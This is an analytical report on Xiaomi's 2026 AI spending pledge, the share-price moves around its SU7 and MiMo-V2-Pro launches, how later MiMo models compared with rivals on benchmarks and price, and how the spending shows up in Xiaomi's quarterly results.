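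Lei's pledge of 60 billion yuan did not contribute to the rise on 19 March, because he made it after the Hong Kong exchange had closed. MEXC's *Xiaomi (XIACF) Stock Surges 5% on $8.7B AI Investment* (2026), an article on a cryptocurrency exchange's news page, wrongly credits the pledge with that day's gain. Investors in Hong Kong could first trade on the pledge on the morning of Friday, 20 March, and the shares fell that day.

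### Whether more AI spending was good for shareholders

The investment bank Goldman Sachs expected the AI investment to lower Xiaomi's profit in the near term but raise the company's long-term value. It rated the shares a buy, with a target of HK$41, about 13% above Thursday's close.

Both halves of that can be true, because a share's value depends on profits many years ahead. Suppose the whole 60 billion yuan is an extra cost, paid in three yearly parts of 20 billion, and investors discount future money at 10% a year. In today's money the cost is

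20/1.1 + 20/1.1² + 20/1.1³ ≈ 49.7 billion yuan.

To make up for it, Xiaomi would have to earn an extra 6.6 billion yuan or so a year indefinitely, starting in the fourth year, which is about 17% of its adjusted net profit in 2025. If Xiaomi would have spent half of the money anyway, the extra amount needed would be half as large. Goldman's case therefore depends on AI becoming a substantial source of profit, either directly or through higher device sales.

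CMB International's *KEY TAKEAWAYS OF NEW-GEN SU7 AND NEW MIMO-V2 MODEL RELEASES* (2026), published on Friday, reached a similar view. The brokerage cut its estimates of Xiaomi's earnings per share for 2025 to 2027 by 6–13%, citing higher AI investment and difficult industry conditions, but didn't specify how much of the cut was due to AI. It kept its buy rating, with a price target of HK$47.16, and thought the new AI models would help long-term growth by making Xiaomi's phones, cars and home devices work better together.

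Investors had reacted less favourably to Tencent's AI spending plans the day before. Its managers said they would at least double investment in its Hunyuan model and new AI products in 2026 and buy back fewer shares than in 2025. The shares fell 6.8%, and Goldman lowered its forecast for Tencent's adjusted profit growth that year from 10% to 7%, according to Finet. Xiaomi also announced heavy AI spending on Thursday, but its shares rose, perhaps because it presented a new model at the same time and hadn't told shareholders to expect fewer buybacks.

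Unease about AI spending plausibly explains some of Friday's selling, but the pledge contained little new information. Lei had already said Xiaomi would spend more than 16 billion yuan in 2026, and three years at that rate come to 48 billion. The evening's pledge of 60 billion added about 12 billion to that, all of it in 2027 and 2028. CMB International wrote that management had "reiterated" the 60 billion, which suggests that the sum did not surprise its analysts.

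Friday's closing price was about 20 times the 2026 earnings per share that CMB International's target implies. Applying that multiple to Xiaomi's 2025 adjusted net profit gives a rough valuation of just under 800 billion yuan. If the extra 12 billion yuan were entirely wasted, shareholders would lose about 1.5% of that value. If the whole 60 billion were both new to them and wasted, they would lose nearly 8%, more than Friday's abnormal fall. Few investors can have been that pessimistic on Friday after buying on Thursday, when they already knew of the first 16 billion.

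### Why the shares fell on Friday

The falling market explains less than half of Xiaomi's 8.6% loss. Zhang reported that the shares fell "amid a wider market decline", but if they had moved in line with the tech index, they would have lost only 2.5%. Even that may overstate the market's effect, because Alibaba's 6.3% fall after poor results pulled the index down. Meituan, JD.com and Baidu each lost about 1.9%, and Tencent lost 1%, according to AASTOCKS.

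Most reports that day blamed the price of the SU7. On Wednesday Lei had warned that the new car might cost more because of better equipment and rising supply costs, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported. Xiaomi had been taking reservations at provisional prices well above those of the old model, but the final prices were lower than the provisional ones.

| Version | First generation (yuan) | Provisional price (yuan) | Launch price (yuan) |
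|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 215,900 | 229,900 | 219,900 |
| Pro | 245,900 | 259,900 | 249,900 |
| Max | 299,900 | 309,900 | 303,900 |

Each version cost 4,000 yuan more than its predecessor. Zhang's article wrongly lists each as 4,000 yuan cheaper. Internet Info Agency reported the increase on the night of the launch, and Dolphin Research reported it the next morning. The error may come from confusing the old model's prices with the provisional ones, which were 6,000 to 10,000 yuan higher than the final prices.

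According to Cheng's *Xiaomi's new SU7 faces a tougher test as showroom traffic normalizes*, Lei told reporters after the event that the added materials alone cost nearly 20,000 yuan per car. He said that passing on the full cost could have priced out some buyers. If his figure is right, Xiaomi would earn about 16,000 yuan less on each car than on the old model. Motilal Oswal's *Xiaomi shares drop on margin fears amid EV expansion* (2026), a short note from an Indian brokerage, attributed Friday's fall to this gap.

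Xiaomi's gross margin on cars, the share of revenue left after the cost of making them, was 24.3%, against 17.6% at BYD, according to Notebookcheck. If the old Standard version earned that average margin, its gross profit was about 52,500 yuan per car. With costs up 20,000 yuan and the price up 4,000, the new version would earn about 36,500 yuan, a margin of 16.6%. This estimate ignores sales tax and any savings Xiaomi had found elsewhere in the car, so the true decline was probably smaller.

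Cheng's article, from the following week, cites supply-chain sources who put Xiaomi's 2026 sales guidance for the new SU7 at 120,000 cars. A loss of 16,000 yuan in profit per car would total 1.9 billion yuan, more than twice the whole car business's operating profit in 2025. The loss would also be about 5% of the company's adjusted net profit, and a lasting 5% cut in profit would justify a fall of roughly 5% in the shares, close to the abnormal fall of 6.1 points.

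The match is weaker than it looks, because investors already knew on Thursday that the new car would have better equipment. That evening they learned the final price and how much the equipment cost. The cut of up to 10,000 yuan from the provisional price comes to at most 1.2 billion yuan on 120,000 cars, or 3% of profit. Many investors would have expected some cut, since Chinese car makers often launch below their provisional prices. The price news could explain perhaps half of the abnormal fall.

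Dolphin Research also worried that the average price Xiaomi received would fall. It expected more buyers to choose the Standard version because that version gained the most equipment for the same 4,000 yuan.

The first orders were also modest. Xiaomi announced 15,000 firm orders in 34 minutes on the night of the launch. Cheng reports that the first SU7 had received 88,000 in 24 hours, and the YU7, Xiaomi's later SUV, 200,000 in three minutes. The periods differ, but the YU7 drew far more orders in much less time. A new version of a familiar car was unlikely to match that, and CMB International still called the SU7 highly competitive. But investors who had hoped that better equipment at a slightly higher price would bring a rush of buyers had some reason to sell.

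Motilal Oswal also mentioned analysts' warnings about the rising cost of batteries, lithium and memory chips for all makers of electric cars. These costs probably matter less for the timing of the fall, because they had been rising for months. BYD's shares also rose 0.6% on Friday, according to AASTOCKS, although BYD makes its own batteries and is better protected than Xiaomi.

Other investors may have taken their profits. AllMind's *Xiaomi shares slide nearly 7% after updated SU7 launch*, a machine-written summary of a news report, lists profit-taking and concern about prices and margins, and notes that Xiaomi's results were due the following week. Investors who had bought for the launch had less reason to hold the shares once it was over, and some reason to sell before the results, since higher memory prices were expected to hurt profit.

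Short selling made up 43% of the trading in Xiaomi's shares on Friday, against 17.5% for the market as a whole. The share was even higher for Meituan (49%) and the video company Kuaishou (54%), whose stocks fell only 1.9% and 2.8%. Heavy short selling was common among Hong Kong technology shares that day and can't by itself explain Xiaomi's much larger fall.

Xiaomi's shares had also fallen after an earlier launch. On 26 September 2025, the day after the company presented the Xiaomi 17 phones, the shares lost more than 8% while the tech index lost 2.9%, according to the Taiwanese financial site cnyes. They trailed the index by more than five percentage points, close to Friday's gap, although the launch had a different main product. One precedent is weak evidence, but it makes it more plausible that selling after the launch was a separate cause of Friday's fall.

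The prices for the whole week also fit that account. Quotes from Monday 16 March imply that Xiaomi closed at about HK$33.33 the Friday before. A week later the shares were at HK$33.20, down 0.4%, while the Hang Seng Index had lost 0.7%. Traders who bought ahead of the SU7 and sold afterwards would produce this pattern, but so would a gain on the AI news followed by disappointment about the car.

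## Whether Xiaomi's later models bore out the claim of fast progress

Lei claimed in his post that Xiaomi was improving quickly, that outsiders underrated it, and that rapid upgrades would follow. Release dates are enough to judge whether the upgrades came rapidly. Judging the speed of improvement requires comparing Xiaomi with its rivals, because every large AI company's models got better during 2026. Outsiders' reactions to Xiaomi's new releases are the evidence on whether they had underrated it.

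Xiaomi replaced its flagship twice in the six months after the post.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Total and active parameters | Weights | Price per million input and output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 19 March | over 1 trillion, 42 billion | private at launch | $1 and $3 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 22 April | 1.02 trillion, 42 billion | open | $1 and $3, later $0.435 and $0.87 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 21 September | about 1 trillion, 42 billion | open | $0.435 and $0.87 |

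The three models are about the same size, so the gains between them came mainly from better training. Those gains are clearer evidence of progress than the improvement from MiMo-V2-Flash to MiMo-V2-Pro, because Xiaomi also tripled the model's size between those two.

### MiMo-V2.5-Pro

The April date comes from *MiMo V2.5 Pro*, a page by Doubleword, which hosts the model. It is 34 days after Lei promised rapid upgrades. Xiaomi soon published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model. This came within weeks of Luo Fuli saying in March that an open version would follow once the models were stable.

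The biggest gain Xiaomi reported was in handling long texts. The model's technical summary, *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, gives results on a test called GraphWalks. Each prompt describes a large network of points joined by one-way links, and the model must list either every point exactly a given number of steps from a starting point or every point that links directly to a given one. The relevant details are scattered through the prompt, so skimming doesn't work. MiMo-V2-Pro got worse quickly beyond 128,000 tokens and scored zero on both tasks at one million. At that length, V2.5-Pro scored 0.37 out of 1 on the first task and 0.62 on the second.

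That is a large improvement for five weeks. In March, Xiaomi had advertised a million-token context window for MiMo-V2-Pro, but only about the first eighth of it worked well for this kind of reasoning.

Gains on other tests were smaller. According to The Decoder, MiMo-V2-Pro had scored 78% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs. V2.5-Pro scored 78.9%. On ClawEval, one of the agent tests Xiaomi had cited in March, the score rose from 61.5 to 64, below the 66.3 Xiaomi had listed for Claude Opus 4.6. Xiaomi put more emphasis on efficiency. V2.5-Pro used about 70,000 tokens per attempt on ClawEval, 40–60% fewer than the leading American models.

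Xiaomi also described a few very long jobs, including a Peking University course project in which students spend several weeks writing a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. V2.5-Pro finished it in 4.3 hours with 672 tool calls and passed all 233 hidden tests. Late in the job, one of its changes broke two tests, and it found and fixed the fault. Xiaomi chose this example, and one success doesn't show how often such jobs fail.

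The smaller MiMo-V2.5 may be better evidence of fast progress. It has 310 billion parameters, less than a third as many as the flagship, and Xiaomi reported that it beat MiMo-V2-Pro on agent tests at about half the price. If so, within five weeks Xiaomi had a much smaller model that outperformed its best March model on those tests.

### The reinforcement-learning run behind MiMo-V2.6

The next upgrade took five months. Meanwhile, Franzen (2026) reported for VentureBeat in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, Xiaomi released MiMo Code, an agent that works at a programmer's command line, in June. But the team's main project was to find out how far it could scale up reinforcement learning. Luo said this had taken nearly six months after the release of V2.5, which is slightly more time than had actually passed.

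Xiaomi had used this method on MiMo-7B, rewarding correct attempts at mathematics and programming problems. For V2.6, the attempts were whole agent tasks, including tool use, errors and corrections, and averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens.

The run had 30 steps. In each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, for 25,088 attempts per step and about 750,000 over the whole run. Repeated attempts at the same task allow comparison. If four of the 16 succeed, the trainer can encourage what those four did differently from the other twelve.

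Xiaomi finished the runs for both V2.6 models in under six days, at a cost of $2.62 million for Pro and $850,000 for Flash, the smaller model. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) takes those figures from the company's notice. Pro's cost works out to about $3.50 per attempt. Franzen cites Xiaomi's figures that 43.5% of Pro's cost went to updating the model, 43.8% to producing the attempts and 12.7% to grading them.

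These figures cover only the final runs, not the initial training, the months of experiments or the team's pay. Together the two runs cost about 24 million yuan, or 0.15% of the 16 billion yuan Lei had announced for the year.

A few days before the release, Xiaomi opened a public web page that showed rewards, attempt counts, timings and running costs straight from the training logs, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026). The page also showed the models' coding results partway through training. This publicity made it hard to describe Xiaomi as keeping a low profile in AI, as Lei had done earlier.

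新智元's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026), an enthusiastic article from a Chinese AI news outlet, reports that Luo wrote that this was probably the largest single reinforcement-learning run yet for an open model, and that a team of a few dozen people had put all its computing power into it. Few rivals publish comparable figures, so the claim about the run's size is hard to check.

Xiaomi released V2.6-Pro and V2.6-Flash on 21 September, again under the MIT licence. Both accept images, sound and video as well as text, which in March had required a separate model. V2.6-Pro scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the highest of 114 large open-weight models, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro*. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was close behind with 45, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had 44.

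Xiaomi's own comparisons again made the model look a little better than it was. *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (Dotson, 2026) lists agent tests on which V2.6-Pro matched or beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, including AutomationBench (53.1 to 50.3) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89.9 to 89.1). On the full index, Opus 5 led by 50.7 to 46.3. Both models scored near 90 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which left little room to separate them, and Artificial Analysis had already moved to version 4.0 of that test.

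After its launch, V2.6-Pro ranked first among open models on three more outside evaluations by mid-October, according to 快科技's *小米MiMo-V2.6-Pro上线仅三周* (2026). These tested programming in real code repositories, finding and fixing security flaws, and agent sessions with real users. It came second on a fourth, which tested interactive 3D work. Xiaomi chose which four to publicise but didn't run them, and the ranking from real users' sessions is harder to train for than a fixed set of questions.

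### Why the index score fell from 49 to 46

MiMo-V2-Pro scored 49 on the Artificial Analysis index in March, and V2.6-Pro scored 46 in September. V2.6-Pro is clearly the better model, but it scored lower because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. By September the index was at version 4.3 and combined ten tests, including newer and harder versions of some of the old ones.

Suppose a model averages 49 over ten equally weighted tests, and the firm replaces two tests on which the model scored 80 each with two on which it scores 40 each. The average drops by 8 points, to 41, although the model hasn't changed. The real index weights its tests unequally, but replacing tests can shift its scores in the same way.

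V2.5-Pro's scores are confusing for the same reason. Doubleword lists it at 43, six points below the older MiMo-V2-Pro's score in March, but doesn't give the version of the index. The three-point gap between that 43 and V2.6-Pro's 46 on the September version is therefore not a reliable measure of what the work on reinforcement learning gained. 新智元 wrote that V2.6-Pro offered double the intelligence for the same money, which would put V2.5-Pro at about 23 on the September version, but this is probably an exaggeration. The true gain could be anywhere from 3 to about 23 points.

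It is safer to ask how far Xiaomi was behind the leader on a given date, because both models then faced the same tests.

| Date in 2026 | Xiaomi's score | Highest score | Gap | Xiaomi's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | 49 | 57 | 8 | second among Chinese models |
| 21 September | 46 | 53 | 7 | first among Chinese and open-weight models |
| 23 October | 46 | 58 | 12 | behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 55 |

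Even these gaps are only roughly comparable, because a point may be harder to gain on one version than on another. Xiaomi's score was 86% of the top score in March and 87% in September. It kept pace with the best American companies over those six months, which is an achievement given how quickly they were improving, but it did not close much of the gap.

The October row reuses V2.6-Pro's earlier score of 46. It is fair to assume the score had not changed, because two of the leading closed models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had the same rounded scores in both months.

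### Kimi K3.1 Pro takes the lead

Xiaomi's model had the highest score of any Chinese model for 32 days. On 23 October Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so Xiaomi led the open-weight models for about six weeks.

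Nine points is a big margin on a scale where the top three Chinese models had been two points apart a month earlier. Size explains part of it. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as V2.6-Pro, and K3.1 Pro uses the same base. The rest came from the method Xiaomi had just used. Moonshot reported that it had put far more computing power into reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task at once (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That raised Kimi's score from 44 to 55 in about three months.

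*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) assesses the position in December using a separate measure, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which avoids the problem of changing versions by putting old and new models on a common scale. An open model's lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, and Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. A closed model had first reached 337 about 93 days earlier, so open models lagged by about three months. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.

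Raschka gives no figure for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, but the method implies a minimum lag. If an open model scored below Kimi, closed models had reached its level at least as early as they reached Kimi's. Xiaomi's open models were therefore at least three months behind the closed leaders in December. That is not unusual for open models. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

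Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the ordinary Intelligence Index in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap had been three points in October. The American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, though another change of tests may account for some of the increase. If V2.6-Pro was still nine points behind Kimi, it was about 20 behind the top closed models.

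### Lower prices

Xiaomi led more clearly on price. ProPakistani (2026) reported that V2.5-Pro cost the same in April as its predecessor had in March. By September Xiaomi had cut the price to $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens, and it kept those prices for V2.6-Pro. An agent job that reads 200,000 tokens of code and writes 10,000 cost about $0.23 in March and just under $0.10 after the cut, with a better model. The same job cost $0.50 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, $1.00 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $2.50 with Claude Fable 5.1.

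Running an agent often costs even less, because agents send the same text repeatedly. Xiaomi charges 99% less for input that its servers have already processed and stored. If 180,000 of those 200,000 tokens are repeats, the job costs under two cents.

V2.6-Pro cost an average of $0.13 per task when Artificial Analysis ran its index on the model. Grok 4.7, which xAI released the same day and which also scored 46, cost $3.74 per task, about 29 times as much.

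Xiaomi claimed that V2.6-Pro cost between a twentieth and a sixtieth as much as foreign models of comparable intelligence. Those ratios match the list prices of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra ($10 for input and $50 for output), but both models scored about seven points higher than V2.6-Pro, so Grok is a closer comparison for buyers.

It is less certain that the price cuts reflect technical progress. Xiaomi credited them to engineering in a post titled *Inference Optimizations Behind the MiMo-V2.5 Series API Price Reductions*, and the model's design supports that explanation. Limiting most layers to the latest 128 tokens reduces the memory needed for long texts to about a seventh. But a company with large hardware profits can also sell access below cost to win users, and the two explanations can't be distinguished by prices alone.

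### Use after the free trial

Hunter Alpha's popularity in March was weak evidence of what developers would pay for, and so is later usage. Along with the V2.5 weights, Xiaomi announced a plan to give developers 100 trillion free tokens, about 67 times as many as Hunter Alpha had processed by 19 March. They were worth around $100 million at April's input price. Xiaomi also offered makers of agent tools free access for their users. A high usage ranking for MiMo in the following months could therefore reflect the giveaway as much as demand.

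Xiaomi offered annual subscriptions from $63.36 to $1,056, made long inputs cheaper for subscribers and discounted use at night in China. These offers don't show how many customers it had.

Paid use is even harder to estimate because V2.5-Pro's weights are open, so any company can run it on its own servers without paying Xiaomi. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, counted about 55,000 downloads of the model in one month. Many of those were probably automated or repeated, and few people can run the model at home because it needs about a terabyte of memory. Xiaomi may have gained influence among developers without gaining much income.

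### Anthropic's accusation

Anthropic has cast doubt on how much of the progress was Xiaomi's own. In a report on misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) accused several Chinese companies, including Xiaomi, of distillation, or training a model on another model's output. By its account, Xiaomi saved conversations between MiMo and its users, ran them through Claude and turned the results into training data for future models. Anthropic counted more than 400,000 requests through over 1,500 accounts in 20 days of March and April.

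Most of that traffic began just as the free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi may have offered the trial partly to collect such conversations. If that is right, the free usage Lei cited as a sign of the model's quality also gave Xiaomi material for developing its successors.

Anthropic competes with Xiaomi, so it has an interest in the accusation, but it can see its own servers' traffic, which outsiders can't. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected similar charges by American officials as baseless. Anthropic did not identify which MiMo models used the data or how much it improved them.

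The distillation accusation does little to explain Xiaomi's rise against its Chinese rivals. Xiaomi's total works out to about 20,000 requests a day, compared with about 200,000 for Zhipu and more than 860,000 for DeepSeek, based on Anthropic's figures. Anthropic also attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba in three months. If distillation sped up Chinese models in general, Xiaomi seems to have relied on it less than the others.

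### Whether Xiaomi moved faster than its rivals

Lei's supporters can point out that in six months Xiaomi rose from second to first among Chinese models, without making its model larger and while cutting the price by more than half. It did so with a few dozen people, competing against companies whose main business is AI. In September, V2.6-Pro scored higher than Kimi K3, a model nearly three times its size.

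But Xiaomi's competitors were moving at least as fast. Moonshot gained 11 points in three months, on what appears to be the same version of the index, and overtook Xiaomi within five weeks of V2.6's release. Xiaomi's gap to the strongest closed model barely changed between March and September, then widened. In July, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) attributed American worries about Chinese AI to Moonshot's model.

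Xiaomi improved quickly, but at roughly the same pace as the rest of a very fast field, and Lei never claimed more than that. His promise of rapid upgrades held up well in April but less well afterwards, because a five-month wait for an upgrade is long compared with a rival's three months.

Lei's claim that people underrated Xiaomi has held up best. In September, half a year after Hunter Alpha, Franzen still called the company's place at the top of the open-weight ranking a surprising upset. Chubby, a widely read AI blogger, praised Grok 4.7 that day, then told followers that MiMo-V2.6 was better and much cheaper. The surprise had worn off by late October. When Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived, Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, listed the models it had beaten, with Xiaomi's first, ahead of those from DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI.

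## What the 16 billion yuan covered and what Xiaomi had spent by November

Lei's spending figure is harder to check than his claims about models because Xiaomi does not publish separate accounts for AI. Its results for the first three quarters of 2026, reported by late November, are consistent with AI investment of about 16 billion yuan for the year but can't confirm it. Xiaomi's profit fell by almost half over those nine months.

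### Research spending and capital spending

The 16 billion yuan combined research and development with capital spending, which reduce profit at different speeds. Research and development consists mostly of salaries, rented computing and experiments, and a company deducts most of it from profit in the year it happens. With capital spending, the company pays for servers or buildings early but deducts the cost gradually over the years it expects to use them, which is called depreciation.

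Xiaomi has not published the split. Suppose it spends 11 billion yuan on research and 5 billion on servers that last five years, which is close to what the 2026 results suggest. If all the servers start work on 1 January, the charge against that year's profit, before tax, is

11 + 5/5 = 12 billion yuan.

The other 4 billion reduces profit over the following four years. If Xiaomi instead installs the servers evenly through the year, each server is in use for half the year on average, and the first-year charge is 11.5 billion. If the split were 6 billion for research and 10 billion for servers, the charge for a full first year would be 8 billion. Two companies that each spend 16 billion on AI could therefore report quite different profits.

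Depreciation on servers used for research normally counts as a research expense. Adding a company's research expenses to its capital spending therefore counts part of the cost of those servers twice, once when they are bought and again as they depreciate.

Xiaomi has still not published separate budgets for AI models, applications and robots, but its *Results Announcement for the Three and Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) describes some of the work. In July, Xiaomi released a robotics model with 38 billion parameters and another trained on 100,000 hours of real-world data. Its robots' success rate at loading nuts in the car factory rose from 90.2% to 98%. Xiaomi also built MiMo into the voice assistant in its new operating system, HyperOS 4. About 175 million people used its AI assistant in June.

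### How large the 16 billion was

The 16 billion yuan equals about 41% of Xiaomi's adjusted net profit for 2025, which was a record 39.2 billion yuan. Adjusted profit leaves out gains and losses on investments, share-based pay and a few smaller items, which makes it a better guide to the business than reported profit. The comparison doesn't mean that profit would fall by 41%, because Xiaomi already had AI costs in 2025 and part of the 2026 money was for assets whose cost it would charge to later years.

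The 16 billion yuan was also large next to the rest of Xiaomi's research spending. In December 2025 the company's president, Lu Weibing, expected research spending in all fields to rise to around 40 billion yuan in 2026, zhangxinyue reported. If 11 billion of the AI money was for research, AI's share of that total was about 28%. Using the full 16 billion gives 40%, which overstates the share because the 40 billion excludes capital spending.

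Xiaomi could afford the plan, with 219.3 billion yuan in cash, deposits and similar investments at the end of June. In the first half of the year, it spent about 9.7 billion yuan buying back shares, probably more than it spent on AI.

### The pledges of 60 billion and 200 billion

Xiaomi has not confirmed which three years the 60 billion yuan pledge covers. If they are 2026 to 2028, about 44 billion yuan remains for 2027 and 2028, or 22 billion a year. Lu mentioned the 16 billion and 60 billion figures together on the March earnings call, which supports that reading, but Xiaomi left both out of the business reviews in its first- and second-quarter results. If the three years begin in 2027, the two pledges total at least 76 billion yuan over four years.

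On the first reading, the cost to profit would keep growing. With the same assumed split and server life as before, Xiaomi would spend about 15.1 billion on research and 6.9 billion on servers in each of the last two years. In 2028 it would also be paying for three years' worth of servers at once:

15.1 + (5 + 6.9 + 6.9)/5 ≈ 18.9 billion yuan.

That compares with 12 billion in 2026, and it would be nearly half of the 2025 profit.

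In its *2025 Annual Report*, Xiaomi said it expected to spend more than 200 billion yuan in total on research and development in all fields from 2026 to 2030, excluding capital spending. This total includes the research part of the 60 billion yuan, so adding the two figures would count that part twice.

The larger pledge averages 40 billion yuan a year, the amount Lu had already planned for 2026, so Xiaomi could have met it without increasing annual research spending again until 2031. The total is still nearly twice the 105.5 billion yuan that the company spent in the previous five years.

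Lei repeated the figure in September 2026, and TechNode's *Xiaomi plans RMB 200 billion in R&D spending over the next five years* (2026) presented it as an announcement. He was almost certainly restating the December 2025 pledge rather than committing new money, because the sum and the length of the period were the same and he was responding to a report by the state news agency Xinhua on Xiaomi's technology investments. TechNode links to a Xinhua article from 23 March. The pledge would differ only if its five years started in September, and nothing in Lei's reported remarks suggests that they did.

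### The results for 2026

| Billion yuan | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 99.1 | 108.9 | 107.2 |
| Research and development | 8.95 | 9.23 | 9.24 |
| Change in research from a year earlier | +33.4% | +18.9% | +2% |
| Operating loss on cars, AI and new ventures | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Adjusted net profit | 6.07 | 6.22 | 4.88 |
| Change in adjusted profit from a year earlier | −43.1% | −42.6% | −56.8% |

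The first column comes from Xiaomi's *Results Announcement for the Three Months Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) and the second from its June announcement. The third-quarter revenue, research and profit figures come from *小米Q3财报出炉* (杨, 2026), and the operating loss for that quarter comes from the Korean news site iNews24.

Research spending was nearly flat from quarter to quarter, and year-on-year growth almost stopped. Xiaomi spent 27.4 billion yuan on research in the first nine months. To reach the 40 billion Lu had planned, it would need to spend 12.6 billion in the last quarter, about 31% more than in the same quarter of 2025. At the third quarter's pace, the full-year total would be about 36.7 billion.

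Xiaomi also cut its research staff by 11%, from 26,048 at the end of March to 23,185 at the end of September. If AI spending kept to plan while total research spending fell short, other projects would have received less than Xiaomi had intended, so part of the AI money probably came from within the research budget.

Capital spending was modest in the first half, at 3.27 billion yuan in the first quarter and 3.62 billion in the second, compared with 5.18 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Of this, spending on cars, AI and new ventures rose from 1.49 billion in the first quarter to 2.38 billion in the second.

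### Why profit fell

The fall in profit coincided with Xiaomi's AI spending, but the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused it. On Weibo, the *21st Century Business Herald*, a Chinese financial newspaper, called AI infrastructure one of three main causes of the weak second quarter. Xiaomi's accounts for that quarter can be used to estimate how much each part of the business contributed to the fall. Gross profit here means revenue minus the direct cost of what Xiaomi sold.

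| Change from the second quarter of 2025 | Effect on profit, billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Gross profit on phones | −1.6 |
| Gross profit on home devices | −2.4 |
| Gross profit on cars, AI and new ventures | −0.8 |
| Gross profit on internet services and other items | +0.4 |
| Higher research spending | −1.5 |
| Higher selling and administrative costs | −0.7 |
| Total | −6.7 |

The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. Adjusted profit fell by less than the total, 4.6 billion, partly because Xiaomi received more in subsidies.

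Even if AI caused the whole increase in research spending, it would account for only 22% of the 6.7 billion. Adding the entire fall in gross profit on cars and AI raises that to 34%, which is certainly too high, because Xiaomi attributed the lower margin in that business to fewer sales of its expensive SU7 Ultra cars and higher component prices, as well as AI costs. Phones and home devices account for about 61% of the 6.7 billion.

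Xiaomi's gross margin on phones fell from 11.5% to 8.5%, mainly because components, especially memory chips, cost more. At the old margin, the same sales would have earned about 1.2 billion yuan more. A similar calculation for home devices gives 0.8 billion, so lower margins cost Xiaomi about 2 billion in total. Most of the remaining fall in profit came from selling fewer home devices after China reduced its subsidies for buyers.

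Research spending had played a larger part in the first quarter, when it rose by 2.2 billion yuan from a year earlier. That was nearly a third of the combined fall in gross profit and rise in operating costs. Xiaomi attributed the increase to cars and AI together, along with higher pay for its phone researchers.

The third quarter is the best evidence against AI as the main cause. Adjusted profit fell by about 6.4 billion yuan from a year earlier, the largest drop of the three quarters, while research spending rose by only about 0.2 billion. The phone margin fell from 11.1% to 9.2%, and car revenue fell 19.9%, iNews24 reported. Lu cited high memory costs in phones, and weak domestic demand and tougher competition in cars and home devices, according to the *Shanghai Securities News*. Yicai's *Xiaomi’s Third-Quarter Profit Plunges 68% as Memory Chip Costs Keep Rising* (2026) also attributed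 the fall mainly to component costs and competition.

AI was still expensive for shareholders. The calculations above measure year-on-year changes, so they barely capture AI spending that replaced other research. AI accounted for more than 30% of research spending in the first nine months, according to 杨, or at least 8.2 billion yuan. Adjusted profit over the same period was 17.2 billion yuan. Without the AI research, profit before tax would have been much higher, but Xiaomi would not have had its MiMo models.

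AI spending also makes the car business look worse in the accounts. Xiaomi's segment for cars, AI and new ventures lost 9.1 billion yuan in nine months, after a small operating profit in 2025. Xiaomi has not disclosed how it divides the cost of AI research between its businesses. If it charged most of that cost to this segment, AI research would account for most of the loss, and cars would have been fairly close to breaking even. If it charged much of it to phones, cars did considerably worse.

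### Whether the figures add up to 16 billion

The share of research that went to AI is the most useful number Xiaomi has disclosed for checking Lei's figure. "More than 30%" is only a minimum, so the table below uses three possible shares. It is based on the assumptions that AI research continues at the same pace in the last quarter and that capital spending on cars, AI and new ventures is the same in the second half as in the first, which would bring that capital spending to about 7.8 billion yuan for the year.

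| AI share of research | AI research in nine months | AI research in the full year | Capital spending needed to reach 16 billion | Part of the cars and AI capital budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.2 billion | 11.0 billion | 5.0 billion | 65% |
| 35% | 9.6 billion | 12.8 billion | 3.2 billion | 41% |
| 40% | 11.0 billion | 14.6 billion | 1.4 billion | 18% |

All three rows are possible, though the first leaves little for cars. Xiaomi was launching a new series of large SUVs in 2026, and in the first row cars would have received about a third of the capital budget they shared with AI. If AI's share had been 40%, Xiaomi would probably have announced a higher number than 30%, so the actual split is most likely close to the first two rows.

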